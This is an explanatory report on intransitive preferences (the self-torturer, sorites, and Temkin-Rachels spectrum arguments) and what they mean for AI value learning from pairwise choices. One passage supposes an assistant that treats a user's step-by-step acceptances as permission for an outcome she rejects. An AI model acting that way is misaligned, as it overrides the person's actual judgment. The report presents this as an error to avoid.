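# Learning human values when people accept every step but reject where the steps lead

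## What it means to accept every step and reject the destination

In philosophy and economics, a person has a preference when they favor one thing over another. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, usually assumes that a person's preferences form a ranking from best to worst. But preferences over a series of small changes may not fit such a ranking. A person may prefer each state in the series to the one just before it, yet prefer the starting point to the end. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a person has made a mistake. The question also matters in practice because many AI systems learn what to do from people's choices between pairs of options.

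Suppose an AI assistant offers to take over ten of Nadia's regular activities, one at a time: paying the bills, renewing insurance, booking appointments, ordering groceries, planning meals, sorting photographs, choosing what to read, arranging weekends, buying presents and answering friends' messages. In state 0 Nadia does all ten herself, in state 1 the assistant does one, and so on up to state 10, where it does all of them. Each handover frees an hour or two a week and leaves her a little less involved in her own affairs. When she compares any state with the one before it, she prefers the later state. But when she compares state 10 with state 0, she prefers state 0, because the free time does not make up for no longer choosing her books, planning her weekends or writing to her friends. This report calls each change from one state to the next a step, and calls state 10, compared directly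 with state 0, the destination. Nadia has made eleven judgments, ten about steps and one about the destination.

*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) describes the general pattern, in which someone can repeat an action that has a significant benefit and a negligible downside. Doing it once more always seems reasonable, yet the downsides of doing it many times outweigh the benefits. In the best-known case, from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), a person accepts $10,000 for each tiny increase in an electric current.

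Nadia's answers are more careful than many a real assistant would collect. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that the human role in such arrangements can shrink to "rapid endorsement of a machine-generated option", and that real control takes time, information and enough engagement to contest what the system proposes. Suppose Nadia has all three. The paper also holds that whether delegation helps or harms depends partly on the baseline. Nadia uses two baselines, comparing each step with the state before it and the destination with state 0.

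### Why no single score fits her answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses A ≻ B to mean that A is preferred to B. It treats it as part of the meaning of "preference" that nobody who prefers A to B also prefers B to A. Transitivity is the further condition that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, as when someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

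Nadia's judgments are 1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1 and so on up to 10 ≻ 9, together with 0 ≻ 10. Applying transitivity repeatedly to the first ten gives 10 ≻ 0, which contradicts the last. If she can compare every state with state 0, her judgments also contain a shorter cycle. She prefers 1 to 0 and 0 to 10, so there must be a first state that she ranks below 0. If that is state 6, she considers 5 at least as good as 0, prefers 6 to 5, and prefers 0 to 6. By her own comparisons, the sixth offer improves on state 5 but leaves her worse off than if she had never begun.

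This matters for value learning, which means inferring what a person values from choices, ratings or statements so that an AI can act on it. In the version that *What is ambitious value learning?* sets out, the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises it, and the hope is that it will serve people better than they could serve themselves. Engineers often speak instead of a reward function: a rule that gives each outcome a single number, which a learning system fits to human judgments and then tries to maximise. No such rule can agree with all eleven of Nadia's judgments. Write u(n) for the number that the rule gives to state n. Then

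[u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(10) − u(9)] = u(10) − u(0).

Every score between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores remain. If the rule matches Nadia's judgments of the steps, all ten brackets are positive and so is their sum, but matching her judgment of the destination requires that sum to be negative. Making the steps smaller or less equal does not remove the conflict. If nine steps are worth +1 each, the remaining one must be worth less than −9 to bring the total below zero, which contradicts Nadia's judgment of that step.

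The argument assumes nothing about the scores except that each state has one, which is why transitivity is a condition for representing preferences by numbers in the encyclopedia entry. The philosopher Donald Davidson, also cited there, drew a comparison with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it is unclear what it would mean to measure length with a number.

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for learning from comparisons, has the same limit. Under this model, the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this rules out cycles, and they add a second component to represent them. The scores in a plain Bradley–Terry model can only be a compromise among Nadia's eleven answers, which depends on how often each answer occurs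 in the data.

*What is ambitious value learning?* lets the utility function depend on history as well as on the present state. This helps only if Nadia cares how she reaches a state. For example, she might hate reaching state 10 overnight but accept it after ten separate handovers. If she rejects state 10 even after the ten handovers, the sum is the same as before.

### The resemblance to the heap

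The example resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not, and if two do not, three do not. Repeating this inference leads to the absurd result that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for the puzzle: an ordered series of values that decide whether a word applies, neighbours that differ slightly or imperceptibly, and a word that is true of the first member and false of the last. The puzzle arises from tolerance, the apparent rule that a vague word which applies to one member of the series also applies to its neighbour. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington found the same reasoning in the dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate makes, and in the person who can always leave an unwelcome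 task until tomorrow.

Preferences raise a similar problem. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee stand in a row, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Scores can represent these preferences if only differences above some threshold count. The scores then fall steadily along the row, with each single drop too small to count. A threshold does not help with Nadia, because she is not indifferent between neighbouring states. Each of her ten steps would have to raise the score by more than the threshold, so the last state would score higher than the first, even though she ranks it lower.

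Someone could still build a sorites out of Nadia's case with the phrase "runs her own life", which is true of her in state 0 and false in state 10, though no single handover seems to make the difference. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, argues that step-by-step preference cases such as Quinn's do not work this way. In a real sorites, the later claims depend on the tolerance rule, which a critic can reject. In the preference cases, a person can check each step directly and find a reason for it without inferring anything from the step before, as Nadia does when she judges the seventh offer on its own.

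Asgeirsson's argument about Quinn's case depends on the assumption that the late steps really are worth taking, but the philosopher Luke Elson denies that they are. Elson thinks it is vague where the money stops being worth the pain, so the person moves from steps that are clearly worth taking to steps that clearly are not, with no sharp line between them. Nadia, as described, prefers every step, but it is still open whether she is right to prefer the ninth or the tenth. Her case doesn't involve differences too small to perceive, because she has only ten steps and notices all of them.

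### Four situations that give the same record

A log of the eleven answers does not show why Nadia gave them. At least four situations could have produced the same log, and only one involves a cycle in a single person's settled preferences.

In that one, her values stay fixed, she knows the facts, and the cycle is real. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe a way of choosing that produces such cycles. When people compare options in two respects, they often ignore the one in which the options are nearly alike and decide on the other. For example, an employer might score three applicants for intelligence and experience and treat scores one point apart as equal.

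| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z, both times because of experience. But Z is so much more intelligent than X that the employer, who cares most about intelligence, picks Z over X. In Nadia's case, free time corresponds to experience, and control over her own life corresponds to intelligence. Her control changes too little at any one step to affect her choice, but over ten steps it changes enough to determine it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that a rational person who saw this result would revise some of the preferences that led to it.

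The steps may instead change Nadia. After five handovers she may have lost her taste for planning meals and weekends, so she welcomes the sixth offer with different values from those she started with. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that people's preferences shift as they act on them and as they use technology. In this case, Nadia's preferences need not form a cycle at any one time. She may rank 0 above 10 at the start and reverse that ranking later. Asking her all eleven questions on a single day would help to distinguish this case from a fixed cycle.

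Bad forecasts can also lead a person with orderly values to accept all ten steps. Suppose that every handover gives Nadia free time worth 4 points, while the first handover costs her 1 point, the second 2, and so on up to 10, because each activity she still has matters more as the others go. The steps are then worth +3, +2, +1, 0, −1 and so on down to −6. States 3 and 4 are the best places to stop, at 6 points above the start, while state 10 is 15 points below the start. If Nadia expects every handover to cost 1 point, as the first one did, each offer looks like a gain of 3 and she accepts them all. She discovers the loss only when she pictures state 10 as a whole, or lives in it. Once she learns the true costs, she refuses the fifth offer, without any change in her values. Inattention can have the same effect as a bad forecast. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, suggests in a discussion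 of slippery slopes that people learn from experience not to worry about small changes, and so overlook a series of them that they would have noticed as one large change.

The answers might also come from a household that votes. Suppose there are only two activities, first the bills and then the messages, so the states are 0, 1 and 2. Ben wants to hand over as much as possible and ranks the states 2, 1, 0. Carla would hand over the bills but keep the messages, and ranks them 1, 0, 2. Dev would rather hand over nothing but dislikes half measures, and ranks them 0, 2, 1. Ben and Carla outvote Dev to move from 0 to 1. Ben and Dev outvote Carla to move from 1 to 2. But Carla and Dev outvote Ben in preferring 0 to 2. The household's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no member's own preferences do.

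The Volokh Conspiracy gives a political example with a related structure. A 60% majority votes for school choice limited to secular schools, and a different 60% majority then extends it to all schools. One group of voters, whose support was needed to pass the first measure, ends up with the outcome it likes least. That group's preferences were consistent from the start, so advising it to make them consistent would not help.

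### Stopping at a state and continuing past it

"Nadia prefers state 4 to state 3" could compare two places to stop, meaning that she would rather have the assistant run four activities for good than three. It could also compare two moves, meaning that she would rather accept the fourth offer, with six more to follow, than decline it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that most formal work compares alternatives that exclude one another. Stopping at 3 excludes stopping at 4, but passing through 3 does not exclude arriving at 4, so a description of a preference between moves has to include what comes afterwards. Nadia's ten judgments about steps compare places to stop.

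The difference already matters at the first offer. Nadia prefers state 1 to state 0 as a place to stop. But if she expects to accept every later offer on the same grounds, accepting the first one will take her to state 10, which she likes less than state 0. She can therefore refuse the first offer and still think state 1 is better than state 0. The Volokh Conspiracy makes a similar point about politics, where a person may oppose a modest measure for fear of what other people will do once it passes. Nadia may refuse for much the same reason, except that the later choices she fears are her own. An assistant would be wrong to treat her refusal as evidence that she thinks state 1 is worse than state 0.

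Nadia's acceptances are just as easy to misread. When she accepts the fourth offer, she approves state 4 over state 3, but not a standing rule to take every next step that beats the present state, because that rule ends at state 10. An assistant that treats her ten acceptances as permission for state 10 attributes to her a judgment she never made and overrides her rejection of where the steps lead.

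## The self-torturer: are the preferences really cyclic?

We assumed that Nadia prefers every step. A critic could object that no sensible person would, and that at least one of her ten judgments must be a mistake. That objection is harder to make against Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer, because each step seems to bring a large benefit and no harm.

Quinn imagines a portable medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ by so little current that the wearer cannot feel the difference. Someone agrees to wear the device, with the dial starting at 0. At the start of each week, the wearer may try out and compare different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. The wearer may then stay put or advance by one setting for $10,000, and each advance is permanent. Quinn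 calls this person the self-torturer, and Voorhoeve and Binmore, who retell the case, call her Alice.

Reaching the top setting takes a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, and earns Alice $10 million. She can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at the top she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. This is believable even if the pain is not particularly intense at any one moment because, as White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the current runs for the rest of her life and such a pain could still ruin it.

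Alice can feel setting 1,000 in the weekly trials before she takes her first payment, so her choices can't be explained by ignorance of the pain ahead. They can't be explained by a lack of willpower either. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* lists Quinn's assumptions, including that she can stop at any setting and that she is rational and fully informed throughout.

### The argument, premise by premise

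Quinn's argument needs five premises:

1. Neighbouring settings feel the same to Alice.
2. She cares only about her comfort and her money, and the current affects nothing else.
3. If two settings are equally comfortable, she prefers the one with $10,000 more.
4. She prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.
5. These attitudes are all reasonable.

The first three claims imply that Alice would rather stop at 1 than at 0, at 2 than at 1, and so on up the dial. She also prefers 0 to 1,000, so her preferences form a cycle. Decision theory classes her as irrational for this, which conflicts with the claim that her attitudes are reasonable. The theory's verdict is hard to believe, because most people prefer more money to less, and most would refuse any sum for a lifetime of torture. But the case exposes no contradiction inside the theory, as Tenenbaum and Raffman stress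 in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*.

Quinn also thinks that standard theory tells Alice to advance every week, and so leads her into agony. Voorhoeve and Binmore disagree, arguing that a theorist who considers cyclic preferences irrational would advise her to reconsider them, not to act on them one after another. Quinn thinks that advice avoids the question of how she should act given the preferences she has. His own answer, that she should plan where to stop and keep to the plan, is for someone whose preferences really are cyclic.

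### Can every pair of neighbouring settings feel the same?

Suppose Alice visits each setting many times during her trials and writes down how it feels each time, such as "no discomfort", "slight discomfort" or "great pain". Random processes in her nervous system may make the same setting feel different on different occasions, so her notes give a set of frequencies for each setting. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, use such frequencies to argue that Quinn's first premise is false. Voorhoeve and Binmore adopt this idea and count two settings as feeling the same when their frequencies are identical.

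At setting 0 the device is off, and Alice writes "no discomfort" every time. If setting 1 feels the same as 0, she writes it every time there too. If each later setting also feels the same as the one before, she still writes "no discomfort" every time at 1,000, where she is supposed to be in terrible pain. So how often she writes it must differ between at least one pair of neighbouring settings.

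A finer dial does not avoid this. If "no discomfort" falls from 100% of Alice's reports at the bottom to none at the top, it falls by an average of 0.1 percentage points a step. With ten times as many settings, the average fall is a tenth as large, but there are ten times as many steps. Some neighbouring settings may still feel the same, and on those steps Alice gets the money without any added pain. But if fewer steps add to the pain, those steps must add more on average.

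Voorhoeve and Binmore illustrate the point with two settings near the bottom of the dial.

| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money so far | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| No discomfort | 82% of the time | 81% of the time |
| Slight discomfort | 18% of the time | 19% of the time |

Alice must now decide whether $10,000 is worth spending an extra percentage point of her waking time in slight discomfort. If she is awake for sixteen hours a day, that is nearly ten more minutes a day, or about 2,300 hours over forty years, for which she receives a little over $4 an hour. She may well accept, but she can no longer say that the step adds no discomfort.

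None of this requires Alice to have unusually fine senses. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare her to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If someone keeps raising the voltage by tiny amounts, the display must at some point jump from 0 to 1. They also explain how two settings could seem alike when compared directly but differ when each is compared with 0. Suppose that when Alice comes straight from setting 0, she reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at 750 and 51% of the time at 751. When she moves back and forth between 750 and 751, however, she reports it half the time at both.

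The philosopher Richard Chappell, in a 2011 blog post also called *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, traces the mistake to an ambiguity. "Feels the same" can mean that Alice cannot tell two settings apart, or that they feel exactly alike. If the ends of the dial feel different, every pair of neighbours can still be the same in the first sense, but not in the second. Chappell adds that Alice may be able to tell two neighbours apart indirectly, by comparing each with a third setting. A commenter objected that Quinn's case excludes this, because Quinn can always make the increments smaller.

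But smaller increments would not exclude it. Alice can tell setting 0 from 1,000 but not 999 from 1,000, so her answer has to change somewhere in between. Suppose she can tell 940 from 1,000 but cannot tell 941 from 1,000. Then 940 and 941 differ, although she notices nothing when she compares them directly. As long as her answers are steady, every dial contains a pair like this, however small its increments. If her answers waver, how often she gives each answer must change somewhere instead.

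Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the frequencies measure what Alice cares about. She may care only about how she feels now, and even if she would describe a setting differently at another time, that does not show that she feels any difference now. This would be a good reply if she were choosing a setting for a single moment, but each advance lasts for the rest of her life, and the frequencies show how much of that life she would spend at each level of discomfort.

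The result also weakens Asgeirsson's defence of Quinn, which relies on the step preferences following from the case itself. Quinn's original version supports those preferences by making all neighbouring settings feel the same, but no dial could have that feature and also cause agony at its top setting.

### Carlson's version, with a small cost at every step

The argument from frequencies shows that some steps increase discomfort, but not that any step increases it enough to outweigh $10,000. In 1996, the philosopher Erik Carlson revised the case in a way that exploits this gap. In his version, as Voorhoeve and Binmore present it, Alice admits that advancing may add to her expected discomfort. But she reasons that she should advance because the increase is very slight at most and $10,000 is a great benefit. The combined discomfort of all the steps still outweighs all the money.

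The first objection doesn't defeat this version, which already assumes what the objection proves. Alice can look at the figures for settings 10 and 11, agree that 11 is slightly worse for her comfort, and take the money anyway. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she does this because, like the employer, she ignores the respect in which the two options are nearly alike. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, also holds that the main problem arises even if each setting is noticeably a little more painful than the last. Nadia's case is closer to Carlson's version than to Quinn's, since she notices every handover and knows that she loses something each time.

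Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an everyday case in which the harm is a risk. Suppose each cigarette independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer. A single cigarette would be nearly harmless, but smoking twenty a day for forty years would bring the risk to about 95%. Many smokers would rather have the next cigarette than not, yet think that no amount of smoking is worth the disease. A smoker could know the exact risk of each cigarette and still have both preferences, so better record-keeping would not reveal any hidden difference.

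### Why some steps must cost more than they pay

Chappell answers the revised version in a later post, *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016). If a hundred steps together are not worth taking, their total harm is greater than their total benefit, so the average step does more harm than good. Suppose that each $10,000 is worth 10 points to Alice and that each increment of pain takes away 11. A hundred steps gain her 1,000 points from money and lose her 1,100 from pain, and each step, including the first, leaves her 1 point worse off.

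On these figures, Alice should never touch the dial. That is hard to accept, because a few hundred thousand dollars for barely detectable discomfort looks like a good bargain, and White thinks she should clearly advance at least a few times. The problem is that the figures give every step the same value. Chappell allows for the diminishing marginal value of money, meaning that an extra $10,000 does less for someone who already has a lot. The early steps may then be worth taking even if a longer run of steps is not.

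Suppose instead that each increment of pain subtracts 8 points, the first $10,000 adds 10 points, and each later payment adds 0.01 points less than the one before.

| Setting | Money so far | Value of latest payment | Net value of latest step | Total compared with setting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 10.00 | +2.00 | +2 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | 9.01 | +1.01 | +150.5 |
| 200 | $2,000,000 | 8.01 | +0.01 | +201 |
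| 300 | $3,000,000 | 7.01 | −0.99 | +151.5 |
| 401 | $4,010,000 | 6.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | 0.01 | −7.99 | −2,995 |

The first 200 steps are worth taking. The next one breaks even, and every step after that makes Alice worse off. She is right to want the early payments and to reject the final setting, and these values are not cyclic. If she says that she prefers every setting to the one before, about 800 of those preferences are mistaken.

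The average alone shows that at least one step is bad, but not which one. Chappell's conclusion that the last of a hundred steps is bad also requires the steps to become less worthwhile as they go on. This would happen if additional money became less valuable, or if pain got worse faster as it grew. Elson models the second case, giving money a constant 5 points per setting while the harm from the pain grows by about a third with each setting. By his formula, the best place to stop is setting 10, and from setting 16 on Alice would be better off at 0.

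Arntzenius and McCarthy had already appealed to the falling value of money, and Tenenbaum and Raffman make two replies. One is that nothing guarantees that Alice will reach the first bad step before the point at which she would return all the money. But if a single scale measures her good, this is guaranteed, because her total starts at 0 and cannot drop below 0 until some step has lowered it. In the table, the first bad step is the 202nd, and she does not prefer setting 0 to her current setting until she reaches setting 402.

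Their other reply is to raise the payments as the dial goes up, so that their value to Alice hardly falls. That changes where the bad steps are, but it cannot remove them. If every payment stayed worth 10 points and every increment of pain still took away 8, she would be 2,000 points ahead at setting 1,000 and would not want to go back. For her to reject the top setting, the pain must outweigh the money at some step.

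Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this with the textbook economics of pollution. Allowing some pollution benefits society on balance, but past a certain level each further unit does more harm than good, and the best policy aims for that level. He writes that, for a defender of standard theory, Alice's case has the same structure, and Quinn is wrong to claim that it is rational to prefer the next setting at every point on the dial.

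### Objections to the averaging argument

Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker is a problem for the averaging argument. Suppose that every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same independent risk. The argument then implies that either every cigarette is worth smoking or none is. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, because someone who smokes a few and then quits for the sake of her health seems rational. A defender of averaging must accept the result or identify something that changes between the first cigarette and the ten-thousandth.

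A critic could also deny that each small increase in pain matters on its own. Perhaps Alice wants a relatively pain-free life, as Tenenbaum and Raffman suppose, and no single increment decides whether she has one. Chappell replies with an example in which borderline cases of such a life begin after 20 increments and end after 25. If only the category mattered, a rational person could prefer a rise from 0 to 19 over a rise from 19 to 25, although the first adds more than three times as much pain. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), he writes that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded".

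A commenter on Chappell's 2011 post raised a deeper objection. Averages make sense only if Alice's money and pain can go on one scale, but if her preferences really are cyclic, there is no such scale and no setting is best for her. Chappell answered that her preferences are then unreasonable, because they cannot match what is actually good for her, and that she ought to change them. This assumes that "better than" is transitive, and the commenter replied that Quinn could take the case as evidence that it is not. Without transitivity, the averaging argument shows only that Alice's preferences fit no scale, which Quinn already believed.

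Budolfson describes a case that separates what is good for Alice from what she may reasonably prefer. Suppose she knows she is at the best setting on the dial, and a technician offers her $10,000 to advance it once more, with no further offers to follow. The next setting is worse for her, but the extra pain seems insignificant, while the money seems significant. Budolfson thinks it might seem permissible to prefer the next setting anyway. If it is, Alice could have cyclic preferences without being irrational, even though the settings have a consistent ranking from best to worst.

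That preference would rest on the principle that a significant gain justifies an insignificant loss. Budolfson notes that many will object to this principle because it approves every step in a series of small losses that add up to something terrible. White, by contrast, holds that it makes sense to prefer the higher of any two neighbouring settings, and that to deny this is to deny that there is a puzzle. But if Chappell's scale is right, Alice loses a little by accepting the technician's offer, so accepting is a mistake, though a very small one.

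### Not knowing which step is the bad one

Suppose the cycle is only apparent, so that the settings get better for Alice up to about 200 and worse after that, and some of the preferences she reports are wrong. She still has no way to tell which ones. Elson explains this by treating her case as a version of the heap paradox. Some claim of the form "this increment of pain is worth this payment" must be false. On one theory of vagueness, there is a definite first false claim, but nobody knows, or perhaps can know, which it is. On another, it is indeterminate which claim is false.

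Alice would have trouble finding the boundary even if it were perfectly sharp. In the table, the first bad step loses her 0.01 points, about what $10 was worth to her when she began. Her notes would not help much, because she would need roughly 12,000 independent reports at each of the two settings to clearly distinguish the difference between 82% and 81% from chance. At one report a minute, day and night, that takes more than eight days for each setting, longer than the week between offers.

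She would learn from complete notes how each setting feels, but not how much the difference matters to her. Budolfson points out that feeling a pain during a trial is not enough for her to know what living with it is like, or how it compares with the value of more money than she has ever had, which she would have to enjoy while in pain. She can find out only by going up the dial. He adds that even when she reaches the best setting, it will not be clear to her that she has.

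If she compared her present setting with 0, she would see the problem too late. At setting 300 she has already taken 99 losing steps and lost about as much value as her first $50,000 gave her, yet she is still 151.5 points better off than at 0. The bargain as a whole remains worthwhile until setting 402, two hundred settings after the last step worth taking, and Quinn's rules do not let her turn the dial back.

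## Spectrum arguments: can each change be better and the result worse?

Chappell's answer to the self-torturer assumes that "better than" is transitive. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have challenged that assumption with what Temkin calls spectrum arguments. These arguments are about which outcome is better, not which one someone prefers, so pointing out that people's preferences are often inconsistent doesn't answer them.

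### From a year of agony to 33 million years of a hangnail

Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes the original examples. Rachels starts with a year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of slightly milder pain again, and so on down to a mild pain lasting 10^50 years. Temkin starts with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step and ends with a hangnail.

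Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a compact version with 26 pains, A to Z. Pain A is a year of agony, and each later pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long as the one before. Suppose that intensity falls by one point at each step, from 27 for the agony to 2 for pain Z, a hangnail.

| Pain | Intensity | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 1 |
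| B | 26 | 2 |
| C | 25 | 4 |
| K | 17 | 1,024 |
| U | 7 | 1,048,576 |
| Y | 3 | 16,777,216 |
| Z | 2 | 33,554,432 |

Each pain occurs in a different life. The lives are equally long, and apart from the pain they contain nothing good or bad, perhaps because the person spends the rest of the time unconscious. Three claims about these lives are plausible taken one at a time:

1. Each pain from B to Z is worse than the one before it.
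2. Z is not worse than A.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

Two years of almost the same agony seem worse than one, and doubling how long a hangnail lasts seems to outweigh making it a little milder. Yet many people would accept a hangnail for any length of time to avoid a year of agony. Rachels and Temkin think that Z, the long-lasting hangnail, is better than A, the year of agony. But if "worse than" is transitive, the 25 judgments about steps imply that Z is worse than A.

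The same series has Nadia's pattern when someone goes through it backwards. Suppose a person faces 33 million years of a hangnail and can halve the time by accepting a slightly sharper pain, then make the same kind of exchange again and again. Each exchange seems an improvement, but after 25 of them the person faces a year of agony, which seems worse than the original 33 million years of a hangnail.

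Binmore and Voorhoeve object that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. If the drops in intensity can get smaller and smaller, the pain could keep getting milder forever without becoming as mild as a hangnail. Carlson replies that the drops can all be the same size, as they are in the table, so the series reaches the hangnail in a finite number of steps. He also doubts that people can tell infinitely many levels of pain apart.

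Rachels (1998) concludes that transitivity is false. Temkin is more cautious, as Pummer (2017) points out in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*. Temkin thinks the conflict gives us a strong reason to reject transitivity, but he also sees strong reasons to keep it. He calls the hope of reconciling it with our other convictions without giving up much "a fool's quest".

### Does an outcome's value depend on the comparison?

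Temkin suggests that all the judgments about the pains could be right because the factors that matter may depend on what one is comparing. A and B are both agonies, so the extra year determines which is worse. A and Z differ so much in intensity that duration matters much less, or not at all. Rachels adds that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind, even though a series of small differences connects them.

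The rival view is that each outcome has a fixed value. As Muñoz (2022) describes it in *Sources of transitivity*, we score each outcome on its own and call one better than another if its score is higher. Temkin calls this the Internal Aspects View and his own alternative the Essentially Comparative View. If the scores are ordinary numbers, the fixed-value view guarantees transitivity, which is why no set of scores could fit Nadia's eleven answers.

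Temkin faced an everyday version of the problem when he could buy a fireplace for about $800, a more comfortable one for about $1,100, or neither. The cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800, and the more comfortable one seemed worth the extra $300. But $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any amount of fireside comfort, so buying neither seemed better than buying the more expensive one.

Muñoz thinks such cases need not involve values that change with the comparison. He borrows the invented word "ertnog" from the philosopher Toby Handfield. One person is more ertnog than another if they are at least two inches taller or, when the height difference is smaller, if they are heavier. Take three people who are 72, 71 and 70 inches tall and weigh 60, 70 and 80 kilograms, respectively. The shortest is more ertnog than the middle one, who is more ertnog than the tallest, who is more ertnog than the shortest.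 Their heights and weights never change, so fixed scores can produce a cycle if they have more than one dimension and the rule for combining the dimensions is not simple addition. Muñoz admits he has no plausible rule of this kind for values in general. Majority rule among the dimensions could produce cycles, but it would also rank one outcome above another for being slightly better in two respects, even if it were vastly worse in a third.

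Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that comparison-dependence is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity. Muñoz's argument casts doubt on whether it is necessary. It is easier to accept that it isn't sufficient, since a thing's value could vary with the alternatives without ever producing a cycle. Temkin's explanation therefore shows how the pains could form a cycle, but the only evidence that they do is still that the judgments about them seem right. The philosopher Oscar Horta denies that comparison-dependent principles apply to spectrum arguments, and Temkin rejects this claim in *Reply to Horta*.

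A real cycle would also make it hard to choose. Every pain in the series, including the hangnail, would be worse than some other pain, so none would be the least bad. Nebel mentions the worry that this would lead to scepticism about practical reasoning. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues, however, that there are several ways to settle which option in the whole spectrum is best, and that they work whether or not transitivity holds.

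### Lives that contain both agony and ecstasy

Every outcome in the pain spectrum is bad, and Nebel thinks this hides part of the problem with rejecting transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to each of the 26 lives. Suppose this is just enough to make life A, with its year of agony, neither good nor bad overall. (Anyone who disagrees can change the amounts.) Each life still seems worse than the one before, and A still seems worse than Z. But life D, which contains eight years of pain almost as intense as the agony, is surely bad overall.

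Nebel then uses what he calls the badness principle: anything worse than something bad is also bad. Since D is bad and E is worse, E is bad. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so Z is bad. If A is worse than Z, then A is also bad, but we chose the amounts so that A would not be bad. Nebel reaches this contradiction without assuming transitivity.

In another version, the first life contains a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure, while the last contains three years of ecstasy and 33 million years of mild pain. At each step the pain gets longer and milder, and the pleasure gets shorter and more intense. Each life seems much worse than the one before. People who share Rachels's intuitions will think the first life is bad, because of the agony, and the last is good, because of the ecstasy. But if each life is worse than the one before and the first is bad, the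 badness principle implies that the last is bad too.

Someone who believes in the cycle must therefore give up the badness principle or say that none of these lives is good or bad. Temkin's remarks about hair suggest how he might reject the principle. Suppose someone keeps adding hairs to a head while spreading them slightly less evenly. Each change may seem to make the head hairier, but the head could end up with a large bald spot. Temkin suggests that the test for being hairy differs from the test for being hairier than another head, so a head could be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy itself. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards whether it is hairy. He adds that nobody could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second.

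The badness principle is less independent of transitivity than it looks. If "bad" means "worse than a neutral life", the principle is just an instance of transitivity in which one of the three things compared is the neutral life. A philosopher who has already rejected transitivity might not mind rejecting this instance too. Nebel's remark about wanting gives the principle some independent support, though he admits that none of his considerations is decisive. He does show that people who believe in the cycle must give up both a ranking of lives from best to worst and the assumption that a life worse than a bad one is itself bad.

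### Sharp effects of small differences

A person who keeps transitivity and still thinks the hangnail is less bad than the agony has to reject at least one step. One way is to limit how much duration can matter. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by d/(d + 1), where d is its duration in years. The fraction is one half after a year and gets closer to 1 as the pain lasts longer, but never reaches it.

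| Pain | Intensity | Duration in years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 1 | 13.5 |
| D | 24 | 8 | 21.3 |
| E | 23 | 16 | 21.6 |
| F | 22 | 32 | 21.3 |
| Z | 2 | 33,554,432 | 2.0 |

The pains get worse as far as E and less bad after that, and Z is much less bad than A. This ranking is transitive and agrees with the destination judgment, but it has the strange consequence that no pain with an intensity of 21 could be as bad as F, even if it lasted forever, because its badness would always stay below 21. Pummer objects to limits of this kind because a vastly longer pain seems vastly worse, however long the original pain was. He also rejects the alternative, in which a slight drop in intensity can outweigh any increase in duration. He calls both results hypersensitivity to intensity.

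Pummer argues that Temkin faces this problem too, even though he can accept every step. The argument compares pains of different intensities with a single fixed pain, a year of agony at level 27. For each level, we can ask whether pain of that intensity would be worse than the year of agony if it lasted long enough. At 27 the answer is yes, because two years of the same agony would be worse. At 2 it is no, if we agree with Temkin that a hangnail of any length is less bad than the agony. So the answer has to change somewhere between 27 and 2. If it changes between 12 and 11, then some number of years at 12 would be worse than the year of agony, but even a trillion trillion years at 11 would not be.

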